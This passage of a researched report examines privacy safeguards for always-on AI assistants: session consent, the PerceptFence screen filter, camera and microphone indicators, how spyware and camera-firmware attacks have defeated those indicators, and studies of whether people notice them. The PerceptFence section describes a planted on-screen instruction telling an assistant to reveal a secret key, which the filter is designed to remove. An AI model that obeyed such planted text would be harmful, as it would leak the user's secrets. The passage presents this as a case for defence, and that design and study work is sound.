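These sessions come close to per-session consent because the user deliberately starts each one. However, the user does so with a button in the app, which the assistant's maker can move or remove in an update, while the operating system's saved permission usually stays in place. ChatGPT already has an optional setting that starts a voice conversation whenever someone opens the app to a new or empty chat. The setting is convenient, but it means that opening the app to type a question also turns on the microphone.

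Standing access is useful to people whose hands are busy, and Apple gives cooking and driving as examples. The case for it is stronger for people who can't easily use a touchscreen. Gemini's Guided Vision gives spoken cues that help someone read a small label, and it needs live video to respond as the person turns the box. Each rule that protects forgetful users makes this kind of help harder to use. If the screen locks halfway through the label, a blind person must unlock the phone, find the app and turn the camera on again. Some users also can't see an outline or a toolbar, so an accessible session needs audible signals when it starts and stops.

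OpenAI's ChatGPT doesn't accept spoken approval for actions that need consent, so a user in a voice conversation has to approve them on the screen. This caution makes sense, since anyone in the room could say yes, but it is awkward for someone using the assistant hands-free.

Help that arrives unasked is a separate argument, and it comes in degrees. Siri mode can suggest identifying a plant when the user points the camera at it, according to iGeeksBlog's *Visual Intelligence in iOS 27*. That is unprompted help inside a session that the user opened, and per-session consent covers it comfortably. An assistant that warns its owner about picking up the wrong tablets at bedtime has to be watching before anyone asks. No session could cover that unless it lasted all day, at which point the word means little. (Tests of permissions for such proactive assistants come later.)

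The wake word is a compromise between standing access and access by request. A very limited detector always has access to the microphone, while the full assistant gets it one request at a time. This works because a tiny network can discard almost all the audio it receives. A camera meant to notice problems has no obvious equivalent, because deciding whether a scene deserves comment already requires a fairly full analysis of it. Apple's Vision Pro headset, which lets the wearer start Siri by looking at it and speaking, comes nearest, but this gaze trigger only detects requests.

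For a phone's camera, per-session consent looks like the better default, with a time limit that also covers the microphone. Longer access could be a setting for people who need it. The right time limit depends on how many people forget to end a session and how many give up because their sessions keep ending, but the makers' pages can't show either number.

### Filtering what the assistant receives

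Another approach lets the assistant keep its access but removes sensitive material before the model receives it. *PerceptFence* applies this to screen sharing, with separate rules for what the assistant may observe, retain and say. In its example, a shared screen shows a support-ticket number, a secret key and a planted instruction to reveal the key. The filter would let the ticket number through, blank out the key and the instruction, keep the key out of the assistant's memory, and hold back any reply that still contained the key.

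Negi and Beshane, who designed the system, tested the filter on 480 invented screens of the kind a software developer might share. They displayed the screens in a real browser, compressed half of them to imitate a video call, and read them with text-recognition software. Of 968 secrets and personal details that were still readable, the filter removed 889, or 92%. Microsoft's Presidio, an existing tool for finding personal data, removed 58%.

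The filter also removed things the user needed. On three types of screen that the designers had not used in development, it caught 97% of the sensitive values but kept only 76% of the useful text. In each of 50 cases, it deleted the name of the component the user was trying to repair. It caught only about half of people's names, compared with 73% for Presidio. It also mostly missed data that the designers had disguised in ways it had no rule for, such as unfamiliar encodings.

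All the test material was synthetic, and the same two people wrote the screens, the filter's rules and the scoring program. Nobody has shown that the filter works on a live screen, let alone a camera feed. In a separate test on disguised text, adding the memory and reply controls to the filter gave no measurable extra protection. The evidence therefore supports only the "observe" part of the design, and the memory and reply controls remain proposals.

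The medicine label would be a hard case for this method. The filter would have to hide the patient's name and keep the drug's name, but it works by matching patterns and has no general way of finding names outside labelled fields. It also processes only text, so it would not hide a face or a room in the background. The assistant's developer has to install the filter, because it needs control of everything between the capture and the reply. The developer can also switch it off, so it offers little to a user who distrusts the developer.

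## How camera and microphone indicators work, and how far they can be trusted

An indicator helps someone who distrusts an assistant's developer only if the developer's software can't turn it off. Ordinary apps can't turn off the indicators on current phones, but an indicator can fail in other ways. Its design determines how much has to go wrong before it fails. The table is ordered from the weakest guarantee to the strongest.

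| Design | Example | What would have to fail for the sensor to run unseen | Microphone covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark drawn by ordinary system software | Android; older iPhones | The system's record of sensor use, or the program that draws the mark | Yes |
| Light run by the camera's own firmware | Some Apple computers sold until about 2008 | The software inside the camera | Rarely |
| Mark drawn by isolated hardware and software | M4 iPad Pro; MacBook Neo | The isolated system that starts the sensor and shows the mark | Yes |
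| Hardwired light | Recent MacBook Air and MacBook Pro | The light itself, or its wiring | Rarely |

This order assumes that each design is built well. A badly protected light can be easier to defeat than a well-protected mark on a screen, as some older MacBooks showed.

### Android's chain from sensor to dot

On Android, several pieces of ordinary system software produce the dot. When an assistant starts listening, the Android Open Source Project describes roughly this sequence:

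1. The system checks the assistant's permission and opens a record in its app ops log, which marks when the use starts and stops.
2. System UI, the program that draws the status bar, watches for new records.
3. System UI checks whether the user has muted the microphone. If the microphone is live, an icon appears at the top of the screen and soon shrinks to a dot.
4. The mark stays until the use ends. If the app took only a momentary reading, the mark stays for at least five seconds.
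5. If the user taps the mark, another component looks up which apps are using the sensor or have used it in the past 15 seconds, and a dialog names the app.

The five-second minimum is sensible because hardly anyone would otherwise notice the indicator when an assistant took a single reading. The dialog is less reliable for brief uses. It lists every app that is currently using a sensor, but only one app that used it recently, even if several did so within the 15 seconds. If an assistant listened briefly alongside another app, it might not be listed, and its owner would have to check the Privacy Dashboard.

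This kind of indicator shows only the uses that software reports to the record. Phone calls reach the microphone by a separate route, so the telephone software has to report its own use. Android's documentation is also clearer about when the icon appears for third-party apps than for system apps, which include many preinstalled assistants. Wake-word detection is a deliberate exception and doesn't trigger the indicator.

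On Android, a sensor could run unseen only if the record or System UI failed. An ordinary app can't control either, but software that had taken over the kernel, the core of the operating system, could in principle interfere with both.

Windows has had a cruder arrangement that relied on the manufacturer. Microsoft documents a Windows 8.1 setting that displays an on-screen camera indicator on computers with no physical camera light. The default is meant for computers that have the light, so if a manufacturer left out the light and forgot to change the setting, the computer would have had neither indicator.

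### Spyware and the iPhone's dots

Apple added its green and orange dots in iOS 14 (2020). Steffin and Classen (2025), in *Modern iOS Security Features*, found that on older iPhones the dots depended on a system process that apps could communicate with, which left it exposed to attack. They made the dot disappear on an iPhone 8 after removing the phone's usual protections. They think the original dot protects people from apps that use the camera and microphone through Apple's intended channels, but not from an intruder who already controls the phone. Apple has since divided that process into several with fewer privileges.

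Commercial spyware can hide the dots too. In *Research*, a February 2026 article for the news site The Record, Smalley reports that Predator, which researchers have linked to the surveillance of politicians and activists, suppresses both dots while the phone otherwise works normally. The finding comes from Avraham and Ke (2026) at the security company Jamf. In *How Predator spyware defeats iOS recording indicators*, they stress that they analysed what the spyware does after it has taken over a phone. They did not find a new flaw in iOS.

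This is better evidence than a laboratory demonstration because Predator's makers built the feature for real surveillance. It doesn't show how many phones are affected. According to heise online's *MacBook Neo*, the finding applies to at least iOS 18, but it is unknown whether it also applies to the iPhone 16 series, whose chips support a newer indicator design.

On an uncompromised phone, an assistant that records through the normal channels triggers the dot, and none of this suggests that well-known assistants hide their use of the microphone. A missing dot means only that the operating system is not showing any use, so on a compromised phone it doesn't show that the microphone is off.

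### The light on older MacBooks

Software may control the light beside a camera's lens as well as the dot on a screen, though the light looks more trustworthy. Many cameras have their own small processor, which runs a program called firmware. If the firmware controls the light, anyone who can replace the firmware can control the light too.

*iSeeYou* (Brocker and Checkoway, 2014) showed that a program without administrator rights could record from the built-in cameras of iMacs and MacBooks sold until roughly 2008 while the indicator light stayed dark. Apple had included a hardware link that should have turned on the light whenever the camera sent images. The researchers, at Johns Hopkins University, reported the problem to Apple in July 2013. According to Technical.ly, the Washington Post called the work the "first public confirmation" that such spying was possible. The researchers made no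 claim about Apple's later cameras.

The light has to depend on something the camera can't record without, such as its power supply, so that no firmware change can let the camera record with the light off. Other wiring between the camera and the light is not enough. Brocker and Checkoway also recommend protecting the firmware. The maker should store it permanently in the camera, and the camera should reject unapproved replacements and check a cryptographic signature on any update. They still conclude that the proper fix for the light is in hardware.

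In practice, this physical light was easier to defeat than the iPhone's dot. An ordinary program could do it, whereas Predator has to take over the whole phone before it can defeat the dot.

Brocker and Checkoway also object to webcams that let their owners switch off the light, such as the Logitech QuickCam Pro 9000, because malicious software can use the same control. But the owner of an always-present assistant, such as a smart display beside the bed, has a good reason to want its light off at night, and a software setting that allows this also lets an intruder turn off the light.

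Their paper includes two pieces of evidence about what a working light achieves. In online forums, people who spied on others through webcams said they wanted to disable the light and believed that nobody could, so it was evidently an obstacle to them. In the other case, the Lower Merion School District gave its students MacBooks in 2008, and its officials used remote-administration software to capture more than 30,000 images over 18 months. The green light flashed each time, and some teachers were worried enough to cover their own cameras, but the practice didn't end quickly. A working light still depends on people noticing it, which laboratory experiments have tested, and on somebody being able to find out why it came on.

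### A mark that the main operating system cannot hide

Apple's newer design isolates both the sensor and its indicator from the main operating system. In Apple's kernel, all system functions share one privileged zone, so an intruder who breaks into it can reach nearly everything. In an analysis quoted in Tsai's post *Apple Exclaves*, the writer Random Augustine describes exclaves as resources isolated from this kernel and protected even if an attacker controls it. Apple fixes the list of these resources when it builds the operating system. Exclaves are active only on M4 and A18 chips and later generations.

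Exclaves are easily confused with the Secure Enclave, a separate processing unit in Apple's chips that stores encryption keys. Exclave code runs mainly on the ordinary processor cores, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Do M4 chips have a new security processor?* (2025). It is therefore isolated through strict control of memory. Steffin and Classen explain that a small, highly privileged component controls which software may use each part of memory, and the main kernel can't override it to reach an exclave's data. A second, much smaller kernel runs the isolated code.

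Steffin and Classen found a function in Apple's published code that starts a sensor and, according to Apple's comment, will "cause any indicators to display". When the main operating system requests the camera, the same request also displays the indicator. Apple has not published the code for the next stage, so the researchers could not confirm how the indicator reaches the screen. They suspect that the isolated software communicates directly with the display's processor, without involving the main operating system.

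Apple introduced this feature without announcing it. 9to5Mac's *The M4 iPad Pro has a new privacy feature Apple hasn't told anyone about* reports that Guilherme Rambo, a developer who studies the internals of Apple's systems, discovered in 2024 that the M4 iPad Pro was the first device to have it. Apple first described it publicly in 2026, for the MacBook Neo, a laptop with an iPhone chip and no physical camera light.

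Apple's *Mac on-screen camera indicator light* says that the Neo's design prevents untrusted software, "even with root or kernel privileges in macOS", from using the camera without showing the on-screen indicator. Root privileges give a program an administrator's full control. Either the isolated system or its path to the display would have to fail for the camera to run without the indicator showing.

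The word "untrusted" is an important limit on that promise. The design guards against intruders, but Apple still writes the code inside the exclave and decides when the mark should appear. For example, Apple chose to keep HomeView's light off while the exclave looks for familiar faces. Strong isolation makes that rule hard to break, but people in the room might not have chosen it.

### "Almost as secure"

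In Daring Fireball's *Apple Exclaves and the Secure Design of the MacBook Neo's On-Screen Camera Indicator*, John Gruber writes that he had assumed dedicated lights were significantly more secure than on-screen indicators, but Rambo's explanation changed his mind. Rambo wrote that the Neo's indicator is "almost as secure as the hardware indicator light" because it runs in the exclave, and that even an attack on the kernel could not turn on the camera without the indicator appearing.

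The developer Saagar Jha disagreed in a reply that Tsai added to *The Secure Design of the MacBook Neo's On-Screen Camera Indicator* (2026). Jha accepts that the mark is hard to bypass and calls the design a good choice where a hardwired light isn't available. But Jha argues that the mark is still software, which can be compromised "in a way that a hardwired indicator cannot be". Jha adds that sophisticated attacks gain more than kernel privileges "all the time", and that the design is "substantially less secure" than a hardwired light.

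Rambo and Jha agree on how the system works but disagree about how likely an attacker is to get through the extra layer, and there is little public evidence on that. *Is the Secure Kernel really secure?*, an analysis by Antid0te, a firm that sells security training and research tools, found that the small kernel behind the exclaves lacks some common protections. However, its author did not think the weakness he examined was exploitable.

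Jha is right that wiring gives a different kind of guarantee from an exclave. Wiring rules out a whole class of attack, while an exclave is safe only if Apple has made no serious mistake in code that few outsiders can inspect. Apple's repair instructions, *MacBook Neo Troubleshooting Camera Issues*, call the mark a "software privacy indicator" and tell technicians to erase and reinstall macOS if the camera and the mark still don't work after tests have found no hardware fault. Rambo's "almost" is still fair for most owners, since an attacker would need to defeat the isolated system as well as the main one, and few people are worth that much effort.

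People may also miss an on-screen indicator even when no intruder is involved. One reader of Tsai's post asked whether a matching green background would hide the dot. Another argued that people know what a webcam light means but have learned to ignore things that pop up on a screen. Apple's short description addresses neither point.

### What a hardwired light can and cannot tell people

Apple's MacBook Air and MacBook Pro have a separate light next to the camera. According to heise online, Apple designed the camera so that nothing can activate it without also switching on the light. The security researcher Vesselin Bontchev points out in a comment on Schneier on Security's *Apple's Camera Indicator Lights* (2026) that some other notebooks connect the light to the camera's power supply. If the wiring is sound, no software, including the manufacturer's, can turn on the camera without the light.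 The camera could run without a visible light only if the light burned out or somebody covered it or tampered with the machine.

A hardwired light is reliable, but it shows only that the camera is running. Unlike Android's dialog, it can't name the app using the camera, and on HomeView it would stay lit all day.

A hardwired light therefore suits bounded camera sessions well, because it turns on and off with the session. For ambient capture, a designer has to choose between a light that is always on and a light whose meaning depends on software, which is what HomeView has. An always-on light is accurate, but people will probably stop looking at it. A possible compromise is two lights, one wired to the sensor and one that software turns on when full pictures or sound leave the isolated part of the chip. The wired light would confirm that the device is sensing, and the other would keep the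 distinction that Apple wants to show. Two lights would take up more space, and visitors would need to learn what each one means.

### Cutting off the microphone

Microphones went without indicators for much longer than cameras. Bontchev notes that microphones still normally have no hardware light, and says one advantage of Apple's on-screen indicator is that it can show microphone use too. Rambo says the exclave protects the Neo's microphone indicator the same way it protects the camera indicator.

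Since 2018, MacBooks with Apple's T2 security chip have disconnected the microphone when the lid is closed, according to MacRumors' *2020 iPad Pro Includes Microphone Hardware Disconnect Security Feature* (2020). Apple's *Hardware microphone disconnect* describes a sensor that detects when the lid has shut, for example from a magnet or the angle of the hinge, and sends an electrical signal to a simple circuit that nobody can reprogram. After a delay of up to half a second, the circuit either blocks the lines that carry sound data to the main chip or cuts a signal the microphone needs to run.

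Most Apple laptops that disconnect the microphone when the lid is closed do so in hardware alone, including every one with Apple's own processors. Apple designed the disconnect to stop even software with kernel privileges, or the firmware on its security chip, from using the microphone. The closed lid blocks the camera's view, so the camera is not disconnected. iPads from 2020 onwards also disconnect the microphone, but only when the owner closes a compatible case over the screen.

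The disconnect guarantees that a laptop's microphone is off when the lid is closed, a state anyone can recognise at a glance. None of the dots can guarantee that the microphone is off. However, the disconnect doesn't show when the microphone is on, and an always-present assistant does most of its listening in situations the disconnect doesn't cover. It gives no protection when the laptop is open, and it can't work on an iPhone, which has no lid. Many people keep their assistants on phones, and heise online notes that iPhones seem to rely on their software indicators alone.

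### Shutters and switches

A camera shutter gives the same kind of assurance as a closed lid, but the owner can use it while working. Microsoft sets rules for manufacturers that include one. It recognises mechanical shutters, shutters moved by a motor or magnet, and "kill switches" that disable the camera electrically. All must act physically or in hardware, without software, "since software can be compromised". They must also never give a false impression of privacy. Once the owner closes the shutter, the camera must not capture any picture through it until the owner reopens it by hand.

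Microsoft discourages manufacturers from adding camera privacy shutters and switches. Its *Privacy shutter/switch notification* warns that people will activate them by accident and then wonder why the camera doesn't work. Windows and its apps still treat the camera as fully functional, but the picture is dark, or the device substitutes a still image, perhaps with an arrow pointing to the shutter. Microsoft requires devices with these controls to report whether they are active so that the software can explain the problem.

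Apple advises against covering a MacBook's camera because closing the laptop over the cover could damage the display, heise online reports. But a US Defense Department security rule for its own Windows 11 computers, reproduced by STIG Viewer (2026), requires built-in cameras to be covered when not in use, unless they are disabled in the computer's start-up settings. Users must be able to disconnect an external camera at the end of a meeting. The rule exempts phones and tablets, leaving the decision on those to a local official.

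Accidental activation is a nuisance, but one worth accepting on a device whose assistant might otherwise see all day. A shutter is also the only control discussed here that a visitor can check without knowing anything about the device, if it is visible from across the room. It does not block sound, however, and few people who see a closed shutter would think to ask about the microphone.

Mute switches are harder to judge by appearance, because one may cut the circuit while another asks the software to ignore the sound. Android's device-wide microphone switch is the second kind, since the operating system sends apps silence. It works well against apps that obey the system, including nearly every assistant, but offers much less protection if someone has compromised the system. Manufacturers should state which kind they use. This matters most on a speaker with no screen, where the switch may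 be the owner's only quick way to stop the listening.

All these controls also turn off the assistant. Someone who relies on a wake word because they can't easily use their hands may not be able to slide a shutter or reach a switch either. For that person, a physical cut-off needs to be large and close by, or someone else has to operate it.

### A recording sound that the device checks

Small wearables may have no room for a light that the wearer can see. An Apple patent application published in August 2026, *Secure Audio Indicators For Electronic Devices*, proposes a sound instead. According to Kuo (2026), in *Apple's Smart Glasses Recording Patent Puts a Microphone in Charge*, a dedicated secure audio processor that ordinary apps can't reach would generate the sound when the camera or microphone starts capturing. A secure microphone with its own protected connection would pick up the sound,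 and another secure processor would check that the device played it as intended.

That last check addresses a weakness in most indicators, which is that a system can send the command to turn on a light without checking that the light came on. Here the device would detect the signal in the room, so software that silenced the speaker could not also fake the confirmation. The application also covers imitations of the sounds that devices use to pair with each other, which the device could detect and disrupt through its speaker.

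Kuo points out that these safeguards all defend against malicious software and would do little if someone taped over the speaker. Makers of camera glasses have instead mostly tried to stop owners from covering or removing the indicator lights. The application mentions alerting other people as well as the wearer, but Kuo reads it mainly as a way to inform the wearer, who can't see a light that faces outwards.

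A sound is also brief, whereas a light can stay on for as long as the recording lasts. A brief sound suits a short, deliberate capture, such as the Apple Watch's Live Rewind feature, which Apple says plays a chime even when the watch is on silent. But someone who joins a conversation ten minutes after a chime has no way to know it sounded, and a device that repeated it all day would soon be unbearable. Ambient capture would therefore need a lasting sign alongside even a perfectly verified chime.

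Apple describes the check in a patent application, but it applies for patents on many things that it never makes. Nobody outside the company can yet test whether the check would work in a noisy street.

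## Laboratory experiments on whether people notice indicators

A light that software can't turn off still doesn't help people who don't see it. Three studies tested whether people notice indicators by switching on a camera or microphone, or pretending to, while participants were busy with something else. One used the light on a laptop, and the other two used Android's on-screen indicator. In all three, people often missed the ordinary indicator, and in some tasks nearly everyone did.

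### A webcam light that came on for ten seconds

*Somebody's Watching Me?* (Portnoff, Lee and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment with 98 people recruited through a Craigslist advertisement for a study of how people do tasks on a laptop. The researchers did not tell them that the study was about webcams.

Each participant sat at a Toshiba laptop with a blue light beside the camera lens and spent 10 to 15 minutes reading a passage, writing an essay, playing a game or watching a talk. At a random moment after the first five minutes, the webcam recorded for ten seconds and the light came on. Participants then took a short paper test at the desk, with the laptop open in front of them, and the webcam recorded for another ten seconds.

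An exit survey then asked whether anything unexpected had happened. Of the 98 people, 27 (27.6%) mentioned the light or the webcam for the computer task, and nobody did for the paper task. The next page listed possible events, including the light, the recording and decoys such as a change of desktop background. From this list, 44 people (44.9%) ticked the light for the computer task and 5 (5.1%) for the paper task.

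The true rate of noticing probably lies between the rates from the open question and the list. The open question misses people who saw the light but forgot it or didn't think it worth mentioning. The list may overstate the rate, because reading that "a light above the screen turned on" can suggest an answer to people who remember it vaguely or not at all.

Ninety-four participants also let the researchers use the webcam's footage. It shows 46 (49%) looking at the camera during the computer task and 4 (4%) during the paper task. These totals are close to the prompted ones, which is some reassurance that people weren't guessing. However, the webcam filmed only while the light was on, so there is no record of how often people glance at that part of a laptop when the light is off.

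Of the 46 people who looked at the camera during the computer task, 33 did so immediately and the rest within four seconds. Nobody else looked in the remaining six seconds. The change in the light seems to have caught people's attention, and a light that stays on all day changes only when it first turns on.

The paper task is the better guide to always-present assistants, because people are usually near a smart speaker or a hallway display without looking at it. The 5% figure doesn't carry over directly, since a speaker's light may be larger than a laptop's. Everyone did the paper task second, so some people might already have got used to the light. Portnoff and colleagues found no significant correlation between noticing the light in one task and in the other, but that test wouldn't detect an effect that reduced everyone's attention equally. Still, the simplest explanation for the drop from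 45% to 5% is that people were looking down at the desk.

### Seeing a light and knowing what it means

Of the 98 participants, 44 ticked the light for the computer task. Of those 44, 20 ticked only the light, and the other 24, about a quarter of all participants, also ticked the recording.

Portnoff and colleagues don't conclude that the other 20 failed to understand. Participants could tick several answers, but some may have ticked the first one that fitted and moved on. The totals support this caution. The answer about the recording was ticked by 33 people, so nine must have ticked it without ticking the one about the light, and at least some of those nine had presumably seen the light. About a third of the participants reported a recording, and the number who understood the light could be higher.

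Understanding the light may not be enough to make people act. In December 2013, the same researchers surveyed 492 American webcam owners online. Nineteen had seen their webcam light come on when they weren't using the camera, and 18 of those thought this was normal or somebody's mistake. The other, a ransomware victim, covered the lens with black electrical tape. About a third of all respondents either thought a hacker couldn't spy through their webcam or weren't sure, and 41% were comfortable changing clothes in front of an open laptop. Nineteen people is a tiny group, but most of them weren't concerned, which is a problem for any design that relies on a light to warn users.

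### A red camera that filled the screen

The researchers then tried a signal that was much harder to miss. They recruited 81 new people, who all watched the talk and then took the paper test. For 37 of them, only the blue light came on. The other 44 also saw a translucent red camera symbol, which filled the screen and blinked three times, then shrank into the top right corner and blinked there for seven more seconds.

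| What participants reported | Light only, first experiment (98 people) | Light only, second experiment (37) | Light and red symbol (44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator, computer task, unprompted | 27.6% | 16.2% | 65.9% |
| Indicator, computer task, prompted | 44.9% | 40.5% | 93.2% |
| Indicator, paper task, unprompted | 0% | 2.7% | 40.9% |
| Indicator, paper task, prompted | 5.1% | 5.4% | 59.1% |
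| Recording, computer task, prompted | 33.7% | 37.8% | 25.0% |
| Recording, paper task, prompted | 5.1% | 5.4% | 18.2% |

The symbol clearly drew attention, even from people working on paper, but it did not significantly improve understanding. A smaller share of people reported a recording with the symbol than with the light alone during the computer task, and a larger share did during the paper task, but both differences were small enough to be due to chance. Some participants did not recognise the symbol as a camera, and one described "flashes of a faint red arrow".

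The symbol differed from the light in size, colour and movement, so the experiment can't show which difference made it work. Slow blinking is probably not enough. In a pilot, the researchers blinked the ordinary light once every two seconds and found no significant improvement, although their hardware couldn't blink it faster.

### The dot on a simulated phone

Guerra, Scalabrino and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Privacy Indicators*, tested Android's indicator with 122 Android users. Participants used imitations of four well-known apps in the browser on their own phones. Two tasks, sending a photograph and making a voice call, made the use of a sensor obvious. In the other two, the simulated app used a sensor without any visible reason, turning on the camera while people posted a tweet and the microphone while they looked for a song.

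One group saw the indicator in two of the four tasks, and a second group saw it in the other two, so the researchers could compare each task with and without it. After every task, they asked participants whether the app had used the camera or microphone and, if so, when. An answer counted as correct only if the person also identified the right moment.

These conditions made participants more likely to notice the indicator. Before they began, they read Google's description of it, tried a demonstration and confirmed that they understood. After the first task, they also knew what they would be asked.

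The table gives the number of correct answers, including those from a later 38-person experiment that compared the standard indicator with a pop-up message.

| Task | Sensor use | No indicator | Standard indicator | Standard indicator, later experiment | Pop-up, later experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a photograph | Camera, obvious | 58 of 63 | 53 of 57 | 15 of 19 | 19 of 19 |
| Making a voice call | Microphone, obvious | 35 of 57 | 47 of 63 | 13 of 19 | 17 of 19 |
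| Posting a tweet | Camera, unexplained | 0 of 57 | 4 of 63 | 0 of 19 | 16 of 19 |
| Finding a song | Microphone, unexplained | 0 of 63 | 2 of 57 | 4 of 19 | 11 of 19 |

In the obvious tasks of the main experiment, participants gave 100 correct answers out of 120 with the indicator and 93 out of 120 without it, an odds ratio of about 1.45. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33). Most people could answer correctly from the camera preview or the call screen alone. Nearly all of the small gain came from the voice call, where the share of correct answers rose from 61% to 75%. The indicator may help a little with microphones, which give fewer visible clues, but the experiment was too small to settle that.

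The unexplained tasks are a fairer test because the indicator was the only clue. Just 6 of 120 answers (5%) were correct. The difference from the 0% rate with the indicator hidden narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059), and even that comparison favours the indicator. Nobody could have known about the sensor when the indicator was hidden, so the researchers excluded two people who said they had spotted it. This fixed that rate at zero, while a lucky guess with the indicator visible still counted as a success.

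Expecting the question didn't help much either. The song task came last, after participants had answered the same question three times, and 55 of 57 still missed the microphone.

The researchers then showed participants screenshots of the tasks in which the indicator had appeared, including one with the indicator visible, and let them change their answers. In the unexplained tasks, only 10 of 114 wrong answers became correct. Some participants may have been impatient, since they could keep their answer by moving on. But distraction can't be the whole explanation, because they had no other task by this point. Apparently, people can fail to recognize a small dot in plain view as a sign that the microphone is on, even shortly after being taught what it means.

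The pop-up showed a red camera or microphone icon and a line of text naming the app, while red bands widened and narrowed at the sides of the screen. In the unexplained tasks, participants gave 27 correct answers out of 38 with the pop-up and 4 out of 38 with the standard indicator. Some of these participants had already taken part in the main experiment, and all of them had just seen a demonstration of the pop-up. A first-time user would probably do worse, but the gap is too large to dismiss. Eight of the 19 people shown the pop-up while looking for a song missed it or got the moment wrong.

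### Where people looked

Asking people afterwards whether they noticed an indicator tests their memory as well as their noticing. To avoid relying on memory, *Visual Attention and Privacy Indicators in Android* (Guerra, Milanese and colleagues, 2024) tracked the eyes of 29 university students as they used a web app on their phones.

The students alternated between three quizzes and three games. Soon after each quiz or game began, an indicator appeared without warning and stayed for eight seconds. The researchers compared three designs. One copied Android's usual icon in the corner of the screen. Another, the "disk", pulsed and changed between green and yellow. The third, the "edge", was a small coloured bar that slid across the top of the screen and faded.

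During the quizzes, students looked at the disk for 2.11 seconds on average, the usual icon for 0.97 seconds, and the edge design for 0.01 seconds. During the games, they looked at the disk for only 0.22 seconds on average and didn't look at the other two at all. The disk drew more attention than the usual icon when students had attention to spare, but an absorbing game removed nearly all of that benefit.

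Android's five-second minimum display time seems long enough for a person doing a quiz. Those who looked at the usual icon did so after 2.2 seconds on average, and those who looked at the disk did so after 1.8 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance. A longer display might not have helped the players, who showed no sign of looking up during the eight seconds they had.

The comparison between designs is weaker than the comparison between quizzes and games because every student saw the designs in the same order. The usual icon appeared in the first quiz and the edge design in the last, by which time students may have learned to ignore whatever appeared at the top of the screen. The researchers plausibly blame the edge design's small size and its position, but the experiment can't separate these explanations.

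The measurements were also rough. WebGazer software estimated each student's gaze from the phone's camera, and the researchers counted any gaze within 250 pixels of the indicator as a look at it. *How Well Does Webcam Eye Tracking Work "in the Wild"?* (2026), a large validation study that includes WebGazer, excluded phones, so it doesn't show how accurate the method was here. The researchers also dropped 40 of their 174 observations, mostly because students had finished a task too quickly, often before the indicator appeared.

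### Why people miss things in plain view

**Inattentional blindness** is the failure to notice something visible because attention is elsewhere. In the best-known demonstration, which *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes, people watched a video and counted basketball passes while someone in a gorilla costume, or a woman with an umbrella, walked through the game. Participants missed the intruder 46% of the time, and an indicator dot in the corner of a phone is much less conspicuous than a person in a gorilla costume.

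People can miss an object even when they look straight at it, as *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (2025) explains. This limits what eye tracking can prove. A student who never looked towards the indicator almost certainly missed it, but one who looked at it for two seconds may still have missed it. The results from the games are therefore more conclusive than those from the quizzes.

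People can miss an unexpected object even when it flashes. In *Transient Signals and Inattentional Blindness in a Multi-object Tracking Task*, Palmer, Yamani and colleagues (2018) asked 120 people to follow moving objects on a screen while an unexpected cross passed among them. The cross kept the same brightness, changed brightness once or flashed repeatedly. People noticed it more often when its brightness matched that of the objects they were following. What people are looking for affects what they see, so someone who opens a music app may miss a microphone indicator because they are rarely looking for one.

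**Habituation** means that people respond less and less to something they meet repeatedly, whereas inattentional blindness can make them miss an indicator the first time it appears. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes research that used brain scans to measure habituation to security warnings. It adds that people who learn to ignore warnings in one setting may do the same in a similar one. If indicators work the same way, someone who sees a hundred harmless green dots during video calls could learn to ignore one that signals unwanted recording.

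While an assistant waits for a wake word, Windows shows a constant microphone icon, whereas Android keeps its icon off. Research on habituation favours Android's approach, because people can get used to a constant icon and should find Android's more noticeable when it appears. However, nobody has tested the two side by side.

The three indicator studies offer only limited, conflicting evidence about habituation. In the 2023 phone experiment, 33 of the participants who were shown the indicator during an unexplained task already used a version of Android that has it. Four of them noticed it, compared with 2 of the other 87, so experience seems to have helped slightly. Portnoff and colleagues found the opposite among people whose own webcams had once come on unexpectedly. When prompted, 5 of those 24 people reported the indicator during the computer task, compared with 81 of the 143 who had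 never had that experience. The researchers suspected that something other than the experience itself explained the difference. For instance, people in the smaller group were more likely to cover their cameras at home and may have stopped relying on the light.

Repetition can also make people more aware. *DataCrumb* (2026) describes a physical device that signals background web tracking to the people who live with it. They said they gradually learned to notice it, and one said, "You kind of start picking up on which ones are always lighting up." These are self-reports about a new object they had agreed to try, but the device gave them a changing pattern to learn from, unlike a light that never goes off.

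### From ten seconds to a whole day

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often people notice the indicator on an always-present assistant, or on any device that senses for hours at a time. The three main studies used single sessions and showed each indicator only briefly: the webcam light for ten seconds at a time, the eye-tracking study's indicators for eight seconds, and the dot in the 2023 phone experiment for part of a short task. These results don't show whether people who miss an indicator in the first ten seconds would notice it in the next ten minutes, or whether people who notice it at first would still do so months later.

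People could notice a continuous light more reliably than a brief one because they have many chances to glance at it, or less reliably because it rarely changes and they soon get used to it. Finding out would require a study lasting weeks in people's homes, with occasional questions about whether the device was sensing at that moment. The light would also need to be off for some periods, so that people couldn't score well by always answering yes.

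Johnson, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *I'm trying not to get hacked*, used the real indicators on real phones. They started audio and screen recording in the background while seven adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities looked up the weather. The researchers list nobody as having noticed the microphone dot, and when they pointed it out, some participants mistook it for a Wi-Fi or battery symbol. The group was very small, and participants knew that the study concerned security and privacy, which should have made them more watchful.

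In *I Know You're Listening*, Park, Kim and Song (2025) gave a voice assistant visual signs that it was listening. They studied how the conversation flowed and how people perceived the assistant, not whether people noticed the signs.

There is even less evidence about bystanders. All three main studies put the indicator on the screen or laptop that the participant was using, and a visitor is unlikely to get a better view than that. *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* (Bukhari, Sajid and colleagues, 2025) considered people near a recording headset who are distracted, for example by reading or filling in a form. Seven students rated the usefulness of possible indicators from written descriptions. They gave purely visual designs low ratings for distracted people, which fits the laboratory results, but they were only imagining the devices. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing*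 points out a similar gap in a study of camera glasses, which collected wearers' experiences and their accounts of bystanders but did not directly measure how many bystanders noticed.

The participants in the main experiments also didn't represent the full range of people who live with assistants. Portnoff and colleagues recruited adults aged 18 to 72, but about two-thirds of the participants in the 2023 phone experiment were under 25, and the eye-tracking study used only students. Older people with weaker eyesight might notice indicators less often. In the 2023 experiment, though, neither education nor a background in computing predicted who saw the indicator, so technical knowledge may do little to help people notice one.

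### The cost of a louder signal

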